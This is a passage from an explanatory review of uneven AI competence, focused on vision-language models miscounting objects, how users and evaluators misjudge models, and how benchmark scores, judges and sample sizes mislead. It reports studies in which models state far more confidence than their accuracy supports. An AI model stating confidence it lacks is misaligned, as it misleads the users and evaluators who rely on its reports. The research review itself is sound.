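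Tsiokos trained three such networks and used probes to see which totals the networks had learned to represent. Before training, a probe could read the slot-1 total from a network's activations 26–37% of the time. After training, it succeeded 97–98% of the time. For the other four slots, its success rate fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible probe still read those totals about 38% of the time, so the information was still present but harder to read.

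On average the networks predicted almost perfectly, with less than a fortieth of the error of a predictor that ignored earlier turns. But on some specially built sequences their probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points. The switch's two settings differ by the same amount, so a network that had lost track of the switch would make an error of this size.

Three further networks, trained on more varied sequences, misread the category of a board (a set of slot totals) in 473 of about 73,000 checks. In 433 of those cases, the slot-1 total was between 11 and 13 or between 23 and 25, close to a cutoff. A slight error in the total leaves the category unchanged at 5 but changes it at 12. Small, smooth errors inside a network can therefore cause sharp failures at particular inputs.

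Tsiokos then separated five things that "knowing the total" might mean. A probe may be able to read it, the network may compute it exactly, the total may reach the part that makes the prediction, it may survive further training, and the prediction may come out right. Each can fail while others succeed:

- Some networks had learned to output the totals but did not use that output for their predictions. Connecting the two cut misread boards from 331, 725 and 637 in three runs to 117, 43 and 39.
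- Networks that received the exact totals through a separate input for each possible value misread at most two boards. Those that received the same totals as fractions misread between 10 and 317.
- One more training step on prediction alone reduced networks that had computed every total correctly to at most 13 correct boards out of 128.

Each of the first two comparisons used the same data on both sides, so gaps in coverage can't explain the differences. This is the study's main challenge to Gans's account, though coverage could also matter. It is also another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from probes like the one that found Pang and colleagues' 75 stones.

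The evidence comes from one artificial task, networks of about 40,000 parameters, and three runs per condition. Some failures remained unexplained even when the networks received exact totals. It is unknown whether large vision-language models lose information in the same ways.

### Abilities that leave little trace

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that competence is uneven because AI systems are bad at learning abilities that leave few traces in their training data. That data consists mostly of what people write and do, which shows the results of thinking but little of the thinking itself. The paper's examples of these abilities include monitoring one's own work, changing strategy, learning throughout life, finding new explanations, common sense and emotional intelligence.

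In one example, three leading models from late 2025 were asked to build a web application with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included impossible positions. In a follow-up session, Claude Code kept making this mistake despite repeated feedback, even though it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. A novice programmer might struggle with the code but would probably notice that the puzzles didn't work.

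They also found that developers rarely test these abilities. Of the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, almost all tested abilities on which AI has made partial progress, such as planning and logic, and few tested the least explored ones. GPT-5.2 sorted the benchmarks, so the exact proportions are less certain.

Counting fits the argument about data better than it fits the list of missing abilities. Mineault and colleagues put visual perception in the group that AI has largely mastered, and they don't discuss counting. But a person who counts 23 chairs usually writes down only "23", leaving no record of the pointing and keeping track. Mineault and colleagues propose training models on records of how people do a task, and the points that Deitke and colleagues collected for Molmo are a record of that kind. Models trained to point before answering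 counted better beyond the numbers they had practiced, which modestly supports the proposal.

Their analysis of long tasks is less convincing. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task that a model completes half the time rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours of human work. The length it completes 80% of the time stayed about a fifth as long. So the curve kept the same relative shape as the models improved, much as in Gans's model of scaling.

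For people, tasks completed 80% of the time are about a twenty-fifth as long as those completed half the time. Mineault and colleagues take this as a sign that people recover better from mistakes, which is true of very long tasks. But if a person and a model both completed half of all 16-hour tasks, these ratios imply that the person would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 40 minutes, while the model would reach it on tasks of up to about three hours. The person would do better than the model on tasks longer than 16 hours but worse on shorter ones.

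### Aren't people uneven too?

A good mathematician may be a bad driver, so unevenness alone doesn't distinguish AI from people. Morris and colleagues accept this and call a model jagged only if its strengths and weaknesses differ from those of a human population.

The stronger reply is that human abilities go together more predictably. Mitchell (2026) points out in *Jagged Intelligence* that having one skill often predicts having similar skills in people, but not in AI. Jia and colleagues' results show how large the mismatch can be even within counting. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the exact total for 72% of the dot pictures and Qwen3-VL-8B for 52%. When the two models had to tag each object, in dot pictures and crowded photographs, Sonnet missed 78 of every 100 objects and the Qwen model missed 47. A person who counts better than someone else would not normally be so much worse at pointing to the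 objects.

A related objection is that measuring AI against humans is arbitrary, since human abilities would look strange if measured against AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject a single scale of intelligence and expect AI to combine abilities in unfamiliar ways.

Attempts to put one number on jaggedness have a serious problem, because the number depends on the people the model is compared with. Morris and colleagues measure how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average on each task, then take the standard deviation of those scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 above average in mathematics and 1.02 below on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. But the people it was compared with in mathematics were contestants in a difficult contest. Ordinary adults would have done much worse, so comparing the same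 model with them would have given a higher index. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would get an index of about 0.47, because people's scores have different averages and spreads on the two tests.

The objection is weaker for unevenness within a skill, because a video of 20 cubes and a video of 21 are similar by almost any measure, not only a human one. Judging these systems against human abilities is also useful in practice, since people decide when to rely on the systems and know their own abilities best.

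### Will the gaps close?

Some gaps have already narrowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, made progress on HoloCount's dense pictures. On Morris and colleagues' two tests, the index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, mostly because the score on visual puzzles rose from 41% to 75%. Gemini 3 Pro also had little room left to improve in mathematics, where it scored 14.25 out of 15. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last but allow that it may be a passing stage. Mineault and colleagues concede that ordinary AI research may remove it before their proposal has any effect.

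Progress on one gap is little evidence of progress on the others. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 model versions for as many ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions. The stronger models produced more ideas on average, but their results also varied more from question to question. Some of that extra variation is expected with a higher average, because the score had no upper limit. Still, even the strongest models did poorly on some questions. These differences were useful, since groups of models produced more ideas than any single model.

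A new model can also be weak where nobody was looking, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was when the objects in the question weren't there.

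## How do users misjudge where a model can be trusted?

A user sees only a small share of what a model can and can't do. A pharmacist who has watched a model read a smudged label has to guess whether it can also count the tablets in the bottle. That guess would be safe for a human assistant, because nearly everyone who can read a drug label can count to 30, but it may be wrong for an AI system. The pharmacist can't see where the model is unreliable.

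### Guessing the next answer from the last one

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) define the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered a different question, x′.

In an online survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how an unnamed model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, on subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 before-and-after judgements.

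For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate; for example, they inferred nothing about arithmetic from a correct answer about a sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those as the survey went on. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, BERT identified the first about 81% of the time, so people's inferences follow a pattern. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

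Users can misjudge a model when they expect its abilities to go together as a person's would. Study participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked who was playing where on a soccer team after several players swapped positions, but failed a nearly identical puzzle.

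### When the better model serves its user worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly but fails at everything else. The second answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. The second model is better by any ordinary test. But users who see that the first can do only arithmetic will use it only for that, while those who see the second solve multivariable calculus problems may also trust it with single-variable calculus, where it fails.

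Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, and the user gains 1 from each right answer and loses α from each wrong one. The first model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, so it is worth 100. The second gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so it is worth 200 − 100α. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good (α > 1), the user is better off with the first model, even though it is weaker.

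The same could happen in a pharmacy. A pharmacist might have a model that reads every label correctly but gives such absurd pill counts that she ignores them. A better model reads labels just as well and counts groups of up to four pills perfectly, but miscounts half of all larger groups. The pharmacist sees it read a few labels and count three pills, and starts using it for everything. With 100 labels, 100 small groups and 100 large ones, it gives 250 right answers and 50 wrong ones. If a right answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts α, the better model is worth 250 − 50α, which is less than the first model's 100 when α is more than 3. A wrong pill count could easily do more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

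How sure a user should be before relying on a model also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a mistake does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, and b is the chance that the answer is right. Relying on the model is then worthwhile when b > α(1 − b), or b > α/(1 + α). If α is 99, the user should be more than 99% sure.

Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate what people would expect of eight real language models after seeing one answer. They then scored how well these expectations matched the models' actual answers, giving wrong answers α times as much weight as right ones. Three of the models scored as follows:

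| Certainty a user needs | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when mistakes carried a small penalty and lowest when the penalty was largest. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

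The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. In the bottom row, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's wrong answers. The scores imply that people would give those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whether they came from GPT-4 or the much weaker Alpaca. The score is also an average, so it doesn't reflect that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes. People might trust each of its mistakes slightly more and still suffer fewer of them. The survey participants also didn't hand any work to a model.

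Misjudging AI can make people's work worse or keep AI from improving it. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) cites two experiments from 2023 in which people used AI for work. In one, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who coined the phrase "jagged technological frontier", gave highly trained consultants access to GPT-4. The consultants became less productive overall when they misjudged whether a task was beyond it. In the other, Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists high-quality AI predictions, but the radiologists gave them the wrong weight, so their diagnoses got no more accurate.

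### Easy failures and hard successes

Dreyfuss and Raux think people misjudge an AI system because they assess it as a teacher assesses a student, assuming that one underlying ability explains all its results and that problems are as hard for it as they are for people. They call this human projection.

For students, the reasoning is sound. Suppose strong students solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 70% and 20%. If half of all students are strong, a single result changes the odds like this:

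| Result | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Solved a hard problem | 75% |
| Solved an easy problem | 58% |
| Failed a hard problem | 33% |
| Failed an easy problem | 14% |

Failing an easy problem is the strongest evidence against a test-taker's ability, and solving a hard one is the strongest evidence for it. This inference holds only if the problems that are easy for people are also easy for the test-taker.

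Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT solved 82% and the average person 67%. ChatGPT did about equally well on the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard, so its failure on an easy problem was no more informative about its ability than its failure on a hard one.

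Another 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on these problems, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done. Both groups were paid for accuracy. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their estimate by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They expected ChatGPT to be affected by a problem's difficulty for people about half as much as a person would be, but it was hardly affected at all. After seeing one of ChatGPT's results, participants lowered their estimates more if it had failed an easy problem and raised them more if it had solved a hard one.

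In a second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% ended up giving it everything and 73% found the best policy.

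Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the gap on easy problems was hard to notice. By a rough calculation, someone who split the 30 easy practice problems evenly between the AI and the people had about a one in six chance of seeing the AI do better. Some participants may have given the AI every problem for that reason. But such bad luck should have affected both groups equally, so it doesn't explain why the human-like version misled more people.

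The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Every answer was useless, but some misunderstandings were ones a person might make. For example, advice on where to install a car seat doesn't help a parent who asked which brand to buy, but it is closer to the question than advice on brands of baby food.

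The stranger mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second then used Dewey, or about 6 and 15 people, so the effect on actual use is uncertain. Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so parents who gave up on it because of a strange mistake probably missed out on good advice.

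*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), an experiment on choices instead of abilities, reports that people projected their own choices onto AI about as strongly as onto other people, but predicted the AI's choices less accurately.

### An experiment that found no such effect

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected the same pattern and registered their predictions in advance. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each correct diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used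 the tool, so it made sense to bid what the chance was worth to them.

The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This doesn't rule out an effect. The sample was chosen to be large enough to detect a difference of about 5 cents, but even going from one error to three lowered bids by only 3 cents. Bids also seem to respond only weakly to the tool's value. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time should be worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time 25 cents. Bids for the less reliable tool were only 6 cents lower, perhaps partly because participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves.

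Some of the other results are closer to Dreyfuss and Raux's. Errors on simple diagrams did lower participants' opinion of how useful AI is in general. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid less than those who saw five on complex ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. Anthis and colleagues found this difference between the groups only in a follow-up analysis, so it needs another test. If it holds up, projection may fade as people get used to AI that fails at easy things. Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiments used a chatbot from 2023, when fewer people had that experience.

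The two studies also gave people different information. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants mostly had to judge ChatGPT from a single result, so the problem's difficulty was one of their few clues. Anthis and colleagues showed participants ten results, with all the errors at one end of the range of complexity, and a summary that gave the error rate. Anyone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, which would leave the average bid unchanged. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people can accept a strange pattern of errors if it is clear enough to learn.

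The range of difficulty may matter too. The diagrams in the demonstration had three to seven boxes, so even the "hard" ones were fairly simple. In the mathematics test, the share of people who failed to solve a problem ranged from 0% for the easiest to 92% for the hardest.

Most likely, people judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans, especially when they have seen few of the AI's answers, but this often has little effect on what they do. Counting errors are worrying because their pattern is hard to learn. A user can remember that a tool fails on simple diagrams, but will find it much harder to notice that a model counts 20 objects correctly and miscounts 21.

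### Thirteen eggs

In November 2026, AI image generators' failure to draw 13 eggs became a trending topic in China. People who asked for 13 got 12, 15 or 16, according to *"AI画不对13个鸡蛋"冲上热搜* ("'AI can't draw 13 eggs' is trending"), a story from China's national radio (Li, 2026). Wang Jinqiao, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the broadcaster that when asked for more than ten of the same object, leading generators draw the right number on the first try only 30–50% of the time.

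The broadcaster asked whether AI was not smart enough or people's expectations were wrong. Li Bohan, of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, said the eggs did not prove that AI lacks intelligence, but showed that its abilities are uneven. Li's reading is more careful than that of someone relying on human projection, who would see drawing 13 eggs as an easy task that only a very poor system would fail.

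The episode involved image generators, and the researchers' explanations are mostly about drawing. Many generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture, without first making a list of 13 eggs. Eggs in China usually come in boxes of 12, 16 or 30, so pictures of 13 are rare in the training data. Thirteen is also prime, so the eggs can't form a neat rectangle. Wang suggested asking for eggs scattered on a table, or for rows of five, five and three.

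Counting the eggs in a photograph is a different task from drawing a given number of them. The strongest vision-language models correctly answer about nine in ten of Roboflow's questions, some of which involve scenes with more than 13 objects. Someone who saw a picture drawn with the wrong number of eggs and concluded that AI can't count would underestimate these models. A user impressed by how well the eggs are drawn might instead trust the picture too much and use it without checking the number.

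### Do the models signal doubt when they miscount?

Users would have to guess less if models flagged uncertain answers, and some do. Che and colleagues noticed that models often hesitated to give an exact number when objects were blurred, crowded or partly hidden. *VisualOverload* (2025), a test with very dense pictures, drew refusals and replies such as "too many objects to count". It scored refusals as answers of zero. Other tests, such as Rong and colleagues', forbid refusals, so test results may understate how often models express doubt in ordinary conversation.

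Researchers have also asked models to state their confidence. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, collected difficult pictures, including some with more objects than anyone could easily count, and found that GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision were usually overconfident. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, gave 13 of the counting pictures to those two models and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for a 95% confidence interval for the true number. The models were overconfident in most of the study's experiments, which also covered questions other than counting. All three models are now long out of date.

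Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested much newer models. They described a kind of question to each model, showed it some examples, and asked how many of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. For counting, they used photographs from CountQA, grouped by the number of objects. All 27 open models underestimated how much their accuracy would fall as the number of objects grew. Of these, 22 predicted almost the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three, so asking such a model beforehand whether it can count the items on a crowded shelf is close to useless.

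Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted their own drop in accuracy better than the open models did. This may not show much self-knowledge, because their accuracy fell far less, so a prediction of little change was closer to the truth. Across all the kinds of visual task that Kim and Moon scored, both models underestimated their accuracy, Claude by 18 percentage points and Gemini by 12.

Newer models can still be overconfident after they have answered. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question answering rather than counting, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on nearly all its answers but got about 82% of them right. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy, so the gap varies by developer.

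The probabilities a model assigns to its answers can indicate doubt that it doesn't express in words. Kim and Moon averaged these probabilities over five questions for each kind of task. The averages gave some indication of which tasks the model was unusually weak at, and its stated confidence gave much less. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a similar gap for two small models tested on degraded photographs.

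But a high probability is weak evidence that a single count is correct. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA counted four baseball players in a picture of three, with a probability of 92%. The study's three older open models all often assigned probabilities above 90% to wrong counts. An average over several questions can show that a model is weak at counting, but not which of its counts are wrong.

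Asking again sometimes helps users judge whether to trust an answer. When the researchers sampled several answers to a question like the one about the baseball players, LLaVA often switched between "four" and "three". In similar tests, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, found that answers were right about 91% of the time when all the samples agreed. But agreement isn't good evidence when a model is biased toward a particular number. A user who asked o4-mini five times about Vo and colleagues' five-legged puma would probably have got the answer "four" every time.

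## How do test scores mislead evaluators?

People who test models for developers, buyers or regulators can check hundreds of answers, while a user sees only a few. But they usually publish a single score, and a model can fail badly on some kinds of picture without lowering that score much.

### The mix of pictures

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact total for 92.2% of Jia and colleagues' photographs of 2 to 10 objects and for 51.0% of their photographs of 8 to 80. Suppose an evaluator combines the two kinds, sparse and dense, in one test. If a share s of the photographs are sparse, the expected score in percent is

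92.2s + 51.0(1 − s).

If 90% of the photographs are sparse, the score is 0.9 × 92.2 + 0.1 × 51.0 = 88.1%. The same model scores 55.1% if 90% are dense. A buyer who saw only the 88.1% and used the model on full shelves would expect a wrong total in about one photograph in eight, but would get one in about half of them.

Companies that run public tests also change them. In Roboflow's *Vision Evals*, which covered five visual tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 86.5% on November 10, 2026. By November 27, Roboflow's ranking covered only two tasks, finding objects and reading text, and the same model scored 70.9%. Someone who compared the two scores without checking the tasks might think the model had got worse.

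An average over tasks can also hide a weakness in one of them. According to Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5* page, that older model averaged 71.7% over the five tasks in October. It ranked first of 63 models on identification, where it got every question right, but 32nd on counting, where it scored 63.5%.

Sorting the pictures by the number of objects helps, but accuracy can still differ between pictures with similar numbers. In Jia and colleagues' sparse set, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on all 30 photographs with 8 to 10 objects. In their dense set, it was right on only 15 of the 20 photographs with 8 to 15. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right on 55 of 60 in the first group and 28 of 40 in the second. Both models did just as well on dense photographs with 16 to 25 objects as on those with 8 to 15, so larger numbers probably don't explain the gap. The two sets come from different collections, and the dense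 originals are only 384 pixels high, so the kind of scene or the image quality may matter more here than the number of objects.

The choice of pictures can even reverse a ranking. These are three of the nine models that Jia and colleagues tested:

| Model | Exact, 50 pictures of dots or shapes | Exact, 90 photographs of 2–10 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.0% | 66.7% |
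| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.0% | 71.1% |

An evaluator who mixed these two kinds of picture would rank the Qwen model above Flash-Lite if dot pictures made up more than about 36% of the test, and below it otherwise.

These samples are small, though. The Qwen model beat GPT-5 mini by two dot pictures, and on the photographs each model beat the next by four. Jia and colleagues also ran all three on larger sets of 272 dot pictures and 180 photographs. GPT-5 mini and the Qwen model nearly tied on those dots, at 57.7% and 57.4%, so the full reversal disappeared. Flash-Lite was still last on dots (52.9%) and first on photographs (73.9%), but chance could account for either of its differences from the Qwen model.

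Flash-Lite's scores on dots are a clearer warning. The 50 pictures were part of the 272, so the model scored 36.0% or 52.9% depending only on which of the researchers' dot pictures were averaged.

### What counts as a right answer

Roboflow asks for a single whole number in its counting questions and scores the replies in two ways. For the main score, another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judges whether each reply is correct by comparing it with the true number. The strict score gives credit only if the reply contains exactly one whole number and that number is right. Suppose a blister pack holds 22 capsules, and a model replies, "There are 12 in the top row and 10 in the bottom row, which makes 22." The judge should accept this reply, but it gets no credit under the strict score because it contains three numbers.

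One entry in the ranking, tested at low reasoning effort, scored 86.5% with the judge but 59.5% under the strict rule. It is almost certainly Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same counting score in *Vision Evals*. Under the strict rule, it would drop from 11th place to a tie for 79th out of 114 entries.

At high effort, Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% under both rules. Extra reasoning raised its score by about 6 points under the judge and 33 points under the strict rule. Most of the 33-point gain must come from tidier replies, since the counts themselves improved only modestly under the judge's scoring.

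The judge's score estimates how often the model finds the right number, which is what a person reading the replies needs to know. The strict score also depends on whether the model replies in the requested form. That matters to a company whose inventory software reads the number automatically, because the software might record 12 capsules.

The judge can also make mistakes. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 91.0% under the strict rule but 90.1% with the judge, even though any reply that passes the strict rule should also satisfy the judge. The judge must have rejected at least one reply whose only number was correct. That reply may have been hedged, as in "at least 22", or the judge may have been wrong. We can't tell from this comparison how often the judge accepted a wrong total.

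Like any measure of exact accuracy, both rules ignore the size of a mistake, so very different models can get similar scores. When Jia and colleagues asked for written reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5 mini both gave the exact count on 12% of the dense photographs, but GPT-5 mini was off by 8.7 objects on average and Qwen3-VL-8B by 70.4.

Evaluators must also decide how to score refusals. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how this decision affected the rankings of Claude Fable 5, which refuses some questions in risky fields. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top on tests where the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. It ranked significantly lower where evaluators treated refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Those tests weren't about counting, but scoring VisualOverload required the same choice.

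### How many pictures are enough?

The counting test in Roboflow's ranking appears to contain 74 pictures. Roboflow doesn't give the number there, but the scores fit it. Single runs scored 91.9%, 93.2% and 94.6%, for example, which are 68, 69 and 70 right answers out of 74.

A model that gets 69 of 74 right might do somewhat better or worse on another 74 pictures of the same kind. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this, gives the range of true accuracies that fit the result:

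(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the share of right answers, n is the number of pictures, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 69/74 and n = 74, the interval runs from about 85% to 97%, so the true error rate could be from 3% to 15%.

The ± that Roboflow prints after most scores is half the difference between the best and worst of three runs on the same pictures. It is easy to mistake for a confidence interval, though Roboflow states that it is not one. The entry with 86.5% has a ± of 0.0 because it got the same score three times, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 92%. Repeated runs measure how much a model's answers vary on the same pictures. Finding out how it does on pictures outside the test requires testing it on more pictures.

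Comparing two models on the same few pictures is also difficult. Only the pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the models are equally good, each of these pictures is as likely to favor one as the other. The chance that five of them all favor the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, and for six it is about 3%. By the usual 5% standard, a lead of fewer than six pictures in a single run is not statistically significant, even if the leading model wins every picture on which the two differ. Six pictures out of 74 is about 8 percentage points, and the top 12 entries in Roboflow's ranking are within 7 points of one another.

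Even a perfect score would leave room for errors. If a model's true error rate is e, the chance that it gets n pictures in a row right is (1 − e)ⁿ. An evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would make a perfect run less than 5% likely. For 74 pictures, the limit is where

(1 − e)⁷⁴ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/74) ≈ 0.04.

A model with 74 right answers out of 74 could still miscount 4% of such pictures, or one in 25.

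To rule out an error rate of 1%, the evaluator needs enough pictures that

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

That means 299 pictures without a single mistake. If the model makes one mistake, the evaluator needs 473 pictures.

These calculations assume that the test pictures are a random sample of the pictures the model will be used on. If those pictures are of several kinds, an evaluator who wants to be sure about each kind needs 299 test pictures of each. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted correctly in all ten of Jia and colleagues' sparse photographs of nine objects, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% for such photographs.

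Running a larger test would cost little. Jia and colleagues' whole study made about 67,000 calls to the models and cost $153, or about a fifth of a cent per call. Collecting enough new photographs and establishing the true count for each one is probably harder.

Some published conclusions rest on far fewer pictures. Roboflow's *Vision Evals (legacy)* describes an older test that gave each model 67 questions, only ten of them about counting. Claude Fable 5 got three of the ten right, according to Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision*, and Claude Sonnet 5 got two. The 95% intervals run from 11% to 60% for Fable 5 and from 6% to 51% for Sonnet 5, so the test could not show which model counts better. Fable 5 scored 63.5% on the newer test, more than twice as high, but that test also used different pictures.

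Roboflow (2026) wrote in its July review of Sonnet 5 that the model's counts are reliable for a few separate objects but not for cluttered scenes. Jia and colleagues' results support this, but the two right and eight wrong answers in Roboflow's review were very little evidence for it.

### What does one result reveal about other tasks?

Evaluators who test a model only on difficult questions assume, as many users do, that it will also get the easy ones right. This is risky. In a counting test, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right on all 20 photographs of eight objects but on only 17 of the 20 photographs of four. The difference could be chance, but the model's success with eight objects still did not guarantee success with four.

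The opposite inference, that a model that fails an easy task can't do a hard one, can be more dangerous. Claude Fable 5 got only three of Roboflow's ten counting questions right but scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Its developer, Anthropic, released it with safety classifiers, which detect requests in risky fields such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a less capable model. These precautions don't prove that Fable 5 could cause serious harm, but miscounting screws would be a poor reason for an evaluator to conclude that it was unlikely to help with a cyberattack.

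Abilities do go together to some extent. In *Vision Evals*, the four models that scored below 30% on counting all scored 33% or less on reasoning, while the three best counters scored between 88% and 91% on reasoning. Without other information, a very low counting score is some evidence that a model is weak in general. But a counting score is poor evidence about a model like Fable 5, which was average at counting and among the best at identification. When wrongly judging a model safe could do great harm, the evaluator has to test the dangerous ability itself.

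Even a direct test can underestimate a model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the exact count for 36% of the 50 dot pictures when it answered directly, and for 58% when Jia and colleagues let it tag the dots and zoom in. A model that fails a test of a dangerous ability might likewise pass with better instructions or tools, so the failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the ones it was given.

One proposed solution is to describe questions by the abilities they require. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues argue that ordinary test scores poorly predict success on individual questions, where a small change can lead to a very different result. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating how much of a particular ability or kind of knowledge a question requires. A model's results on rated questions are used to estimate its ability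 level on each scale. The ratings can also be used to train an assessor, a separate program that predicts whether the model will succeed on a new question. Zhou and colleagues report that the assessor predicts well, even for kinds of tasks and tests it hasn't seen.

*Scales++* (2025) uses the same ratings to choose small sets of test questions. GPT-4o reads each question along with a rubric and rates it from 0 to 5 on scales that include attention and scanning, quantitative reasoning, and spatial reasoning. Two tests labeled as counting tests could get quite different ratings, which would give an evaluator some warning that a score on one might not carry over to the other.

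The counting range, R80, is a simple version of this idea with a single scale, the number of objects. It predicts results on other pictures of dots, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores showed that it doesn't predict results on photographs. More scales should help if they capture what makes a picture hard for the model.

The general scales may be too coarse to predict counting errors. A video of 20 cubes and a video of 21 would almost certainly get the same ratings, so an assessor given only the ratings could not have predicted LLaVA-Video-7B's opposite results on the two. The rubrics also describe abilities that are meaningful to people, which makes the results easier to understand but may reintroduce human ideas of difficulty. For example, counting the legs of a five-legged puma would probably get low ratings on every scale. An assessor for counting would need more information about each picture,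 such as how much the objects overlap and whether a familiar thing has an unusual number of parts.

### What should a test report contain?

A buyer or regulator can avoid most of these mistakes if the evaluator publishes separate results for each kind of picture. Jia and colleagues give enough detail to compile these results for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The intervals are calculated with the Wilson formula.

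| Pictures | Number tested | Exact | 95% interval | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots or simple shapes, up to 60 | 272 | 97% | 94–99% | under 0.1 |
| Sparse photographs, 2–10 objects | 180 | 90% | 85–94% | 0.2 |
| Dense photographs, 8–25 objects | 80 | 70% | 59–79% | 1.8 |
| Dense photographs, 26–40 objects | 40 | 47.5% | 33–63% | 2.0 |
| Dense photographs, 41–80 objects | 80 | 27.5% | 19–38% | 4.9 |

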